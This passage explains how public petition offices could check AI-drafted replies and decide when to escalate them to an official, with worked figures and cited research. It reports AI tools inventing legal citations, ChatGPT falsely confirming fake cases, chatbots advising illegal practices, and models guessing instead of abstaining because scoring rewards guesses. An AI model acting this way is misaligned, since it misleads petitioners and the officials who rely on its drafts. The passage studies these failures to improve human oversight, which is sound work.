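Britain's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which has staff review every letter from its correspondence tool, has had a similar failure in court. According to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1603*, it opposed two extradition appeals with a document that cited two non-existent cases, probably generated by AI. The same cases appeared in a later submission. The High Court found that they made no difference to the appeals, and the CPS apologised for its reviewing lawyer's inadequate check, which had let the false cases reach the court.

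Police in Israel cited two legal clauses when they opposed a request to return a man's phone. His lawyer told the judge that the clauses didn't exist and that he suspected they came from ChatGPT. According to Ynetnews' *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case*, the police representative withdrew the response and said that whoever wrote it had made a mistake in good faith.

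A 2025 American case is closer to the work of a petition office, because the person who signed the document had not written it. A trial judge issued an order that relied on fake cases, and an appeal court had to stop it. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these incidents, quotes a legal journalist who had long expected a busy judge to approve one side's proposed order without checking the citations. An official who signs a model's draft the day before a deadline is in much the same position.

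In court, an opposing lawyer has the training and the motive to look up each cited case. Ms Hale, whose housing benefit stopped, has no such lawyer to check the council's letter, and she is unlikely to look up a regulation it cites against her.

South Korea's police may soon face this problem. Their AI tool has searched case law and helped draft warrant applications since November 2024, and they plan to extend it to investigators' decisions and notices of results, according to Bizhankook's *Is a Competent and Fair 'AI Cop' Possible?* Hwang Seok-jin, a professor of information security, told the magazine there are too few ways to verify what such tools produce. An invented precedent could do lasting harm in a notice telling someone that the police won't pursue their complaint.

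### Wrong advice from MyCity and Air Canada

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, with no official reading the answers first. *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (Lecher, 2024), an investigation for the news site The Markup, found that the chatbot gave advice that was illegal to follow. The chatbot told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash.

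These answers were wrong about ordinary, well-documented city rules, and a few test questions from the responsible departments would have revealed the errors before launch. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

A warning shifts the checking to the person least able to do it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a company can leave the checking to its customers. After a death in his family, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to another page of the airline's website, which said that the airline gave no such refunds after travel.

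Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Mr Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

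The decision concerns a small claim against a company, so it doesn't settle what a public body owes. Its reasoning about responsibility should readily apply to public bodies, especially when an official has signed the letter. The remedy may not, because Air Canada could pay the difference in fares, but an authority usually can't grant a benefit that the law doesn't allow just because its letter promised one. If the council gave Ms Hale the wrong appeal deadline, a tribunal might still accept a late appeal, but that would be at its discretion.

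### How often judges see invented law

South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges between 6 and 16 October 2026. Among those who handle civil, family and administrative cases, about 80% had seen AI-generated false or non-existent precedents, according to The Korea Herald's *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026). The detailed figures are:

| What the judges had seen | Judges | Share |
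|---|---|---|
| Precedents that do not exist | 196 | 80.7% |
| False precedents | 159 | 65.4% |
| False or non-existent laws and regulations | 41 | 16.9% |
| False or non-existent academic works | 10 | 4.1% |

Judging by the percentages, about 243 judges answered these questions. The newspaper also reports that 164 judges had cited false precedents "themselves", but this is probably a mistranslation. Edaily's *판사 10명 중 8명 “AI가 지어낸 가짜 판례 받아봤다* (2026) attributes the citations to the parties themselves and to their lawyers.

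The survey counted how many judges had seen the problem, not how often they saw it, so a judge who had seen one false precedent counts the same as one who sees one every week. For petition offices, the 41 judges who had seen invented laws or regulations may matter more than the headline figure, since replies to petitions cite regulations far more often than court cases.

In the United States, Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found a sevenfold increase during 2025 in the number of lawyers and unrepresented litigants whom courts caught misusing generative AI. Some of that rise must come from judges checking more closely.

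Petitioners use the same models as litigants, so a petition may already contain invented law. If the drafting assistant accepts an invented citation from the petition, its reply will discuss the case as though it were real. The official therefore needs to check the petition's citations too, at least when the draft repeats them.

### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

An office could check drafts far more efficiently if its model flagged those that were likely to be wrong. The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability that a draft is wrong. A developer can also read the probability the model assigns to each word as it writes, though this measures how likely the wording is, which isn't quite the same as how likely the statement is to be true.

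To see whether the numbers mean anything, the office compares them with the results on drafts that officials have checked in full. Suppose it does this for 1,000 drafts:

| Model's confidence | Drafts | Share that are right | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 93% | 42 |
| 90% | 300 | 75% | 75 |
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 45 |

A common summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of drafts in each group:

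0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.062

Even with an average gap of about six percentage points, 75 of the 162 wrong drafts are in the middle group, which an office that trusted the scores would treat as fairly safe. Good calibration alone isn't enough. A model that gave all these drafts a score of 84% would be almost perfectly calibrated, since about 84% are right, but nobody could use its scores to decide which drafts to check.

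The training that makes a language model a helpful assistant can also damage its calibration. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that the expected calibration error on part of a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 afterwards.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped repeated answers by meaning, so that two wordings of the same claim count as one. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the uncertainty is:

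H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model drafts Ms Hale's letter ten times, and six drafts blame a missing payslip, three a change in her household and one a rise in her rent, then H is about 0.90. If all ten drafts gave the same reason, H would be zero. In the researchers' tests, their measure rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time on average, compared with about 69% for a simpler measure that ignored meaning.

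The method detects guesses that vary from one attempt to the next but, as the researchers acknowledge, not mistakes that the model makes consistently. If missing payslips are by far the most common reason for stopped payments, all ten drafts may give a missing payslip as the reason. The score will then show no uncertainty, even though the model didn't get that reason from Ms Hale's file.

The remaining method compares each sentence with the documents that the assistant retrieved. This suits petitions better, because it can flag a reason with no supporting document however often the model repeats it. But retrieving documents doesn't guarantee that they support the answer. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which look up real legal sources before they answer, on more than 200 legal questions. The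 tools gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support their claims, 17% to 33% of the time.

The researchers ran those tests in 2024, and newer tools probably do better. But a better model won't fix some problems with retrieval. A prototype chatbot for daycare applicants answered only from a city's own web documents so that it wouldn't invent anything, yet its accuracy still suffered because the documents contained too little information.

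### What models do when they don't know

A confidence score only helps if something happens when it is low. The CitizenQuery tests found that models almost never abstained on questions about British government services. A developer can change this, as OpenAI showed in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions:

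| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On 1,000 such questions, the newer model would give 20 fewer right answers and 490 fewer wrong ones, but a ranking by accuracy alone would still put the older model first. OpenAI argues that models guess because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a guess can only raise the score. A petition office that counts replies and ignores their accuracy creates the same incentive.

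Even after that improvement, more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong. The test designers chose questions that are hard for models, so these rates exaggerate what an office would see with routine mail. But the comparison shows that a model can learn to abstain much more often while still giving almost as many right answers.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, false premises or missing information. Training models to reason at length before they answer made them about 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should, even in mathematics and science. Careful instructions in the prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

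Ms Hale's question is of this type if the assistant can't see her file. A model that reasons well may produce a more persuasive explanation from the general rules, when the correct reply is that the reason isn't available.

An office can't predict its current model's behavior from the 2025 results, so it should test the version it uses, and test again after an upgrade. It could take old petitions with known answers and remove a necessary document from half of the files. The assistant should answer the complete cases and abstain on the others. If it writes equally confident letters for both, the office can't rely on it to decide when to escalate. Ordinary code could also block any draft about a personal decision until the decision notice is in the case record.

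### Doctors who sent the wrong drafts

Every office that relies on a light check assumes that the official will notice a bad draft. The closest test of this assumption comes from medicine, where some doctors now receive AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Like the officials, these doctors have a queue of personal questions, a file for each person and a fluent draft ready to send.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising primary care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 patient messages. Each message came with a draft reply that the doctor could send, edit or discard. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

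If officials did no better, a light check would remove only a third of the mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contained material errors, about 33 of those would still go out uncorrected under an official's name.

The study shows that an expert's approval is weak evidence that a draft is right. It doesn't prove that the drafts made care worse, because doctors also make mistakes in their own letters and the study had no comparison group that checked a colleague's drafts or wrote replies from scratch. The study was also small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because nobody's health depended on the simulated replies.

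Errors may be harder to catch in real offices than in the simulation. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, whereas a good assistant might get one in 50 wrong, and people tend to miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading letters is a different task, but if the same effect applied, officials would catch a smaller share of errors as models improved, although the total number of wrong letters could still fall.

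Editing a draft doesn't remove its influence. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists answered simulated messages, sometimes alone and sometimes with a GPT-4 draft. The replies that started from a draft stayed close to it in content and differed from what the doctors wrote unaided. A high rate of edited drafts in a petition office therefore isn't proof of independent checking, because officials may have improved the wording but left a mistake in place.

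### Officials who did not defer to the machine

Experiments with public officials have often found much less automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from the algorithm.

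This is good evidence against a special trust in machines. It doesn't show that officials check advice well, because they could be deferring to both sources equally. The doctors' study instead measured how many errors got through, so the two results don't contradict each other. The Dutch civil servants also took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, and it may also have made them warier of algorithms in general.

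In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers and found that they were more willing to trust and follow an AI recommendation when it agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation made no clear difference. An officer who already has an opinion can notice when the recommendation conflicts with it, but a benefits official who reads an AI draft before opening the file has no opinion yet and may take one from the draft.

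The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

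These workers had good reasons to disagree with a faulty score because they had information from the call and the family's records, and assessing the risk had been their job before the tool arrived. A score is also only a number, so a worker has to look elsewhere for reasons, whereas a draft letter includes reasons that may be so plausible that the official sees no need to look for others.

What checkers know before they see the output probably explains the difference between these results better than whether they are doctors or officials. That supports the order of work that Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted in T-323, where the judge reached a decision before using ChatGPT. An official who opens Ms Hale's file and notes why her payments stopped will see at once that a draft about payslips is wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this order on replies to petitions, but an office could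 do so cheaply by planting errors in practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and having half its staff read the file before the draft.

### Checking a draft against the law and the file

An official told only to "review the draft carefully" has to judge whether the letter sounds right, and invented law usually sounds right. A better procedure lists specific sources for the official to open.

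For each rule that the draft cites, the official looks it up in the official source, such as the government's legislation website or the court's own database. They need to confirm four things:

- the rule exists
- it was in force on the relevant date
- it applies to this place and type of case
- it supports the sentence that cites it

Software can do most of the checking of whether a cited authority exists. Lee (2026) reports in *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms* that a South Korean court website has let users check whether a case number exists since February 2026. That would catch an invented precedent, but not the mistake of a lawyer in Gwangju who cited a real article of the Civil Procedure Act on an unrelated point. Another lawyer, in Ulsan, found an unrelated Supreme Court ruling with Gemini, cited it, and admitted to not reviewing it properly.

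Someone therefore has to read the rule that a reply cites. A California appeal court held in September 2025 that lawyers have a basic duty to read every authority they cite, according to a case summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors. The court sanctioned the lawyer even though he argued that he hadn't known AI could invent cases. Officials don't owe that particular duty, but their letters affect people who are less able than a court to challenge a citation.

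Asking a model whether its citation is real does not verify the citation. Jeong cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a lawyer filed six non-existent precedents. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in the main legal databases. He didn't look, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. A second model can still be useful if it is given the official text and marks sentences that the text doesn't support, so the official can verify them quickly.

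For each factual claim about the petitioner, the official opens the entry in the case file that proves it. The drafting assistant can attach a link to the entry, but a link shows only that a document exists. Part of a check on Ms Hale's letter might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | What the official opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped on 1 December | Payment record | Correct |
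| The council had no payslip | List of documents received | Wrong: the payslip arrived on 24 November |
| She has three months to appeal | Official text of the rules | Wrong: the normal limit is one month |
| She owes nothing | Overpayment record | No calculation yet, so the claim has no support |

The first error would have sent Ms Hale looking for a document that the council already had, and the second could have made her lose the appeal. The claim about debt shows why the official needs a third result besides right and wrong. Without one, the official can easily mistake a missing record for confirmation. The official must ask the overpayments team, or tell Ms Hale that the council hasn't yet worked out whether she owes anything and say when it will.

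This procedure checks only what is in the draft, so the official must still compare the letter with Ms Hale's original email. They should also open the decision notice even if the draft doesn't mention it. Ms Hale asked why her payments stopped, and the notice might show that the council stopped them because her earnings had risen.

Checking a draft takes time, but probably less than the AI saves. If a letter has two legal references and five factual claims, and each takes a minute and a half to look up, the official needs about 11 minutes. England's education department expects its assistant to cut drafting from 30 minutes to one, so drafting and checking would take about 12 minutes. Difficult cases and files spread across several systems will take longer, so an office should measure the time before promising savings.

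Some letters need less checking than others. Jeong recommends checking every item in documents that leave the organisation or affect someone's rights, and only samples of internal material. Nearly all of a petition office's letters leave the organisation, but a reply that gives a library's opening hours contains only one fact to look up.

The last step is to record the check. Jeong would keep the date, the tool, the prompt, the output, who compared the output with which source, what they changed or rejected, and who approved its final use. The office should also record the version of the rule and the file entry that the official opened. Keeping the model's draft creates a privacy risk, which the office can limit by storing the draft in the petitioner's case file, under the same access rules and deletion date.

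A short note, such as "Payslip received 24 November; reason corrected from decision notice; appeal limit changed to one month", is more useful than a box marked "reviewed". An official can't easily write the note without opening the file, and a colleague who takes Ms Hale's next phone call can see from it why the letter differs from the draft. The box is quicker, but it proves only that someone clicked it. Jeong argues that a system in which people merely press an approval button can make negligence more obvious, because it leaves a record of a review that never happened. The official also needs the authority and time to reject a draft outright.

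## When to escalate: a rule worked through for one petition office

An office can't rely on a light check for every draft if its officials miss as many errors as the doctors did in their simulated inbox. But the drafting assistant would save officials very little work if they handled every petition in full. The office therefore needs a rule for choosing which petitions to escalate.

### The threshold for an ordinary petition

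Engineers faced this problem when they built machines to read printed characters. Such a machine can classify a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analysed the best policy, which is to reject a character whenever the chance of misreading it exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse a misreading is than a rejection.

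A petition office has to add one thing to Chow's rule, because the officials who take over a case also make mistakes. Let:

- p be the chance that a draft still has a material error after a light check
- q be the same chance after full handling
- L be the loss from a material error
- h be the extra cost of full handling
- w be the expected cost of the delay that escalation causes

Sending the draft costs pL on average, and escalating costs h + w + qL. The office should escalate when pL is the larger of the two, which means when:

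p > (h + w)/L + q

Suppose, for illustration, that L is £2,000, h is £30, w is £10 and q is 0.02. The threshold is then 40/2,000 + 0.02 = 0.04, so the office sends a draft with a 3% risk of material error and escalates one with a 5% risk.

The threshold changes a great deal with the type of petition:

| Petition | Loss from an error | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|
| Library opening hours | £20 | Never |
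| Copy of a document | £200 | 22% |
| Stopped benefit payment | £2,000 | 4% |
| Threatened eviction | £20,000 | 2.2% |

The threshold stays above q, however large the loss. If officials get 2% of fully handled cases wrong, escalating a draft with a 1% risk would make the reply slower and less reliable.

The office has to measure p after the light check, and it will send too many wrong replies if it overestimates how many errors that check catches. If officials catch a third of the errors, a threshold of 4% after the check corresponds to 6% before it. If the office wrongly believed they caught nine in ten, it would set the threshold before the check at 40%, and about 27% of the riskiest drafts it sent would be wrong.

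L is the hardest number to choose. Compensation payments provide ready-made figures, but they cover only part of the loss. England's Housing Ombudsman, which decides disputes between social landlords and their residents, ordered an average of £947 in compensation per upheld case, according to its *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*. Its *Business Plan 2026-27* (2026) puts the cost of deciding a case at £3,020 in 2023-24 and a forecast £2,220 in 2025-26. If L included only compensation, the threshold would be above 100% and the Ombudsman would never investigate a case. But its investigations also get homes repaired and make landlords change their procedures. A petition office should likewise count what an error does to a person's home, health or appeal rights, even though any amount it chooses will be debatable.

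### How a deadline raises the threshold

Suppose the same stopped-payment case reaches an official on the last day before the deadline. Escalating it would almost certainly make the reply late, so w rises from £10 to £150. The threshold becomes 180/2,000 + 0.02 = 0.11.

A draft with an 8% risk of being materially wrong would have gone to an official on the first day, but on the last day the office sends it, even though the risk is the same. If the office sends 100 such drafts, about eight petitioners will get a materially wrong letter, compared with two if officials had handled the cases in full.

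This can be the right choice if the petitioner would lose £150 by waiting. Someone with a court hearing the next morning may prefer a 92% reliable answer to none. But an office can easily include its own interests in w, such as a manager's statistics or a place in a league table. The office pays a penalty like the Dutch one to the applicant, so avoiding it isn't a reason to send that applicant a doubtful letter. If the £140 increase is made up only of costs to the office, w for the petitioner is still £10 and the threshold should stay at 4%.

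Most offices could avoid the problem by assessing each draft on the day the petition arrives. The 8% draft would then go to an official while there was still time to handle it.

### The interim reply as a third choice

On the last day, the office can also send an interim reply and then handle the case in full. Suppose that this holds w at £15, because the petitioner knows what is happening and the office keeps within the law. For the draft with an 8% risk, the expected costs are:

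| Action on the last day | Handling | Delay | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the draft | £0 | £0 | £160 | £160 |
| Escalate and reply late | £30 | £150 | £40 | £220 |
| Send an interim reply, then handle in full | £30 | £15 | £40 | £85 |

When w is £15, the threshold is 45/2,000 + 0.02 = 0.0425, almost the same as on the first day. An interim reply removes nearly all the deadline pressure to send riskier drafts.

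An interim reply lowers w only where the law lets it extend the deadline. Colombia and South Korea accept only certain reasons for an extension, and a warning about delay doesn't by itself extend a Dutch statutory deadline. Without a valid extension, w stays near £150 even if the office sends an interim reply. The software should therefore offer one only if the deadline table shows that the law permits it for that type of petition and that the office hasn't already used it.

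A lawful interim reply can still hurt the petitioner. Suppose the council's decision to stop Ms Hale's housing benefit is dated 1 December and she has one month to appeal. The council's deadline for answering her is 31 December. If it writes that day to say it needs another 15 working days, she may wait for the answer and miss the deadline to appeal. In her case, £15 is far too low. The office should use the interim reply to tell her the appeal deadline and that it hasn't moved. It could also send the answers it has already checked and hold back only the rest.

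The other danger is that the case then sits untouched. The £15 figure assumes that an official starts work on it. If the case joins a queue instead and misses the new deadline too, the delay costs £15 now and £150 later. The true threshold is then 11.75%, slightly worse than if the office had no option to delay.

An office can limit this by allowing one interim reply per petition and requiring a named official to record what they need to find out. It should also measure response times from the original registration date, because otherwise a manager could improve the figures by postponing everything.

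### Petitions that always go to an official

Some petitions should go to an official whatever score the model gives the draft:

- **Danger to life or safety.** The office may have to act before anyone writes a letter, so these cases also need to go to the front of the queue.
- **Children at risk.** A child seldom writes the petition and is unlikely to notice or challenge a bad reply.
- **Refusal of a benefit.** The letter may itself be a legal decision, and the people who most need the money may be the least able to appeal.
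- **Allegations against the office.** A model that learned from the office's letters may repeat its usual defence. The case should go to someone outside the team involved.
- **New or unsettled law.** The model's past error rate comes from petitions that officials answered under the old rules.

The formula already favours escalation when L is very large. The fixed list exists because p may be meaningless in these cases. An office that has seen four petitions about a new regulation can't know whether its drafts are wrong 2% or 20% of the time.

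One objection is that such a list would use up the time the assistant saves. To test this, suppose an office gets 200 petitions a day, and each takes 30 minutes to handle in full or three minutes to check lightly. Without the assistant, the work takes 100 hours a day.

| Share escalated | Hours a day | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| 50% | 55 | 45 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 22.5 |

The objection is partly right. In a benefits office, where much of the mail disputes refusals, the list could easily cover three-quarters of petitions and reduce the saving by two-thirds. But the office could recover the lost saving only by skipping work on the cases where mistakes do the most harm. The model can still help with an escalated petition by drafting the letter after the official has recorded the outcome.

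An office may add a category to the escalation list after every scandal and never remove one. It can review each category by comparing the drafts with what officials eventually wrote. If officials find no material error in 300 randomly chosen drafts from a category, the true rate of material errors is probably below 1%, and the office could consider taking that category off the list. Refusals should stay on the list if the law requires a person to decide them.

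The list also depends on the software recognising the petitions that belong on it. If four petitions a day involve danger to life and the software finds 90% of them, it will miss about two in a five-day week. The office could escalate a petition when any one of several signals is present, including a box the petitioner can tick, and have someone read a daily sample of the rest.

The Housing Ombudsman already sorts its cases in a similar way. It is introducing shorter "focused investigations" for low-risk cases but excludes disputes about antisocial behaviour and service charges from these. It aims to decide 90% of high-risk cases within four months, compared with half of cases generally within six months.

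The Housing Ombudsman's *Business Plan 2026-27 consultation feedback report* (2026) summarises 131 responses, mostly from landlords and residents. Landlords wanted the option of a full investigation when a case is uncertain or complex, and residents supported sorting cases by safeguarding risk and vulnerability. One resident feared a "'tick-box' exercise where complex cases are rushed". The Ombudsman replied that it treats quality and speed as equally important and monitors new approaches during trials.

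### Learning which cases officials handle better

The simple rule uses one value of q for every petition, but officials are better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed accounting for this with a method called learning to defer, in which a model uses past cases to learn when a person is likely to do better than it would.

For a petition x, the rule becomes:

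p(x) − q(x) > (h + w)/L

With the first-day numbers, the right-hand side is 0.02, or two percentage points. If a dispute about a payment has p at 10% and q at 2%, escalation removes eight points of risk, well above that threshold. A question about a new regulation might have p at 16% and q at 15%, because the official is nearly as unsure as the model. Passing it to that official would remove only one point, which is below the threshold. The office needs a specialist with a lower q for such questions, so an escalation list should name who receives each type of case.

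Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a training method that provably approaches the best possible division of work between the model and the expert, given enough data and a flexible enough model. An office can't tell from this guarantee how close it has come with the data it has.

The method also needs records of how well officials answered the same kinds of petition, including those the assistant usually handles. An office that escalates only difficult cases won't have records for the easy ones. It would have to send officials a random sample of easy petitions and have someone else grade the replies.

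It also assumes that officials will perform as they did in the past. If they rush because the queue has doubled, q rises, and a model trained in a quiet month will keep sending them cases they no longer have time to handle well.

### A limit on the share of wrong letters

The office may want a guarantee about errors that doesn't require it to decide how bad each one is. "Conformal Risk Control" (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to get one. The office chooses a maximum error rate, tests its rule on past petitions and picks the loosest threshold that meets the limit with a small safety margin.

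Count a failure whenever the office sends a draft after a light check and the draft has a material error. Suppose that the office has n test petitions, that k of them would have been failures at a given threshold, and that the maximum rate is α. The threshold is acceptable if:

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The office starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the next step would break this condition. With a 2% limit, it can accept up to 19 failures in 1,000 test petitions, but only one in 100. With 40 test petitions, even zero failures gives 1/41, or 2.4%, so the office has to escalate every petition until it has more data.

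The rule guarantees that the chance of a failure on the next petition is at most 2%, averaged over the possible sets of test petitions. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated, though with poor scores the office will have to escalate more petitions. It assumes that a stricter threshold never causes more failures and that the test petitions and the new one are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mix in no special order.

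The 2% covers all petitions, including those officials handle in full. If the office escalates a quarter of its petitions, up to 2.7% of the drafts it sends could be wrong. The overall rate can also hide a badly served group. If 5% of petitioners write in a language the model handles poorly and a fifth of them get wrong letters, those letters add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

A new law, a new version of the model or a change in how people write petitions can break the exchangeability assumption, so the office would need to test again. Loosening the threshold near a deadline also breaks the guarantee, unless the office tested the whole policy with the deadlines included. The office can sensibly combine the two approaches by using the cost rule but never going above the threshold that passes the conformal test. Under this policy, when a doubtful draft reaches its deadline,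 the office has to send an interim reply or answer late.

### When the queue grows faster than the staff can work

None of these methods adds officials. Suppose the office gets 200 petitions a day and escalates 25% of them, or 50, but its officials can handle only 40 a day. The queue grows by 10 a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. A petition that joins the queue at that point waits five working days.

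If nothing changes, the queue reaches 600 after 60 working days, and the wait grows from five days to 15. An office with a 15-day limit would be breaking the law within three months, even if its mail did not increase.

If mail rises to 300 petitions a day, the office escalates 75 a day and handles 40. After 20 days the queue reaches 700 and the wait is 17.5 days, which is past the limit. Extending every deadline by 15 days would only postpone the failure by about 17 working days, and in South Korea it would be unlawful to extend deadlines for this reason.

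Longer petitions can increase the wait as much as more petitions do. If the office still receives 200 petitions a day but each escalated case takes 45 minutes instead of 30, the same officials can handle only about 27 escalated cases a day. After 20 days the wait is again 17.5 days. An office that tracks only the number of petitions wouldn't anticipate this delay.

The queue also affects the threshold. As the wait grows, w increases, and an office that recalculates its threshold daily will escalate fewer drafts. The queue may then stop growing because the office is sending out more wrong letters, and a manager who looks only at waiting times would think the problem was solved.

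It is better to make that choice openly. At 300 petitions a day, the office can escalate only 40, or 13%. Suppose a threshold of 9% would result in 40 escalations. For a petition just below that threshold, sending the draft has an expected error cost of £180, while having an official handle it promptly would cost £80. Escalating one more petition would therefore save about £100 after paying for the official's work. The manager therefore has a good argument for hiring someone.

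Real queues can grow this quickly. The Housing Ombudsman accepted 2,253 cases in 2020-21 and expected more than 13,000 in 2025-26, an increase of nearly 500%. It forecast that, without action, it would have more than 21,000 open cases by the end of 2027-28.

The Housing Ombudsman responded by hiring almost 80 more caseworkers and raising landlords' annual fee from £8.03 to £9.64 per home, according to its news release (2026). It plans to issue nearly 20,000 decisions in 2026-27, 92% more than the year before. But if demand grows by 60% as forecast, it will accept at least 20,800 cases, so even this increase wouldn't quite stop the queue from growing.

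### Are AI-written complaints causing a surge?

The Ombudsman's figures don't show an effect of AI. Complaints to it began rising before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. It explains its forecast by past trends, higher standards for landlords and more complaints reaching the final stage of landlords' own procedures, and doesn't mention AI as a cause. In *Generative complaints*, the journalist Martin Rosenbaum describes obtaining three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies. He saw a broad rise, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in it.

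Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for such surges more systematically in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They define "agentic flooding" as an AI-driven rise in the number or complexity of requests that puts a service under substantial strain. They used language models to find and develop possible cases across 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, and kept 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions.

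Each case had to meet three conditions:

- there was a plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper
- there was evidence that demand had changed
- an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI

Officials did so in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write legal-sounding text and submitted it themselves. The researchers didn't find software agents filing petitions on their own.

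Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts largely blamed AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Longer requests can add as much to a queue as a higher number of requests, so the 90% figure may be more worrying for petition offices.

The study can't show how much of the rise AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues point out that some of the increases began before ChatGPT and that only 25 of their cases have figures over time. Officials can recognise a long chatbot letter more easily than a short form that someone completed with AI, so the sample probably over-represents long letters. Because the study requires a public attribution to AI, it also excludes services where nobody has looked for AI use and may include some where officials wrongly blamed AI.

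One of the researchers reviewed the model's final recommendations and followed them in 2,182 of 2,210 cases. Most of these recommendations were to discard a case, so the high agreement may be justified, but no second person coded the cases independently. The researchers did check every case they kept.

The paper on agentic flooding describes the strain so far as moderate and calls acute operational collapse unlikely, partly because governments can always restrict access. Restricting access would protect the office, but not necessarily the petitioners. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* makes the findings sound more alarming, reporting a warning that public authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly.

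### British offices in the autumn of 2026

By autumn 2026, British public bodies were reporting strain from AI-written correspondence. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, which summarises a Guardian report of 8 November, cites a Labour MP's caseworker who said that AI writes about half the emails her office receives. Local government lawyers said that complaints that used to fill two pages are often ten times longer, and some reach 200 pages. *“쓰레기통 불만이 27장”…'AI 민원' 물량 공세에 골머리 앓는 공무원* (서, 2026), a Korean summary of an earlier BBC report, describes complaints about unemptied bins that were 19 to 27 pages long and cited statutes and case law.

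A model can summarise a 27-page petition in seconds, but the petition's citations may be wrong or come from another country, and one sentence on page 19 may contain a real grievance. An official who relies on the summary could miss that sentence. Public bodies have legal duties to consider, verify and meaningfully answer what people send them, as an article in Local Government Lawyer explains.

*Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales noted a likely increase in the use of AI in its annual report on social services complaints. Many of these complaints would be on the mandatory escalation list because they concern children or vulnerable adults. Chatbots also tend to write in dramatic legal language. If an ordinary complaint describes a missed bin collection as a threat to health and safety, software that searches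 for such phrases will escalate it, and urgent cases will have to wait behind it.

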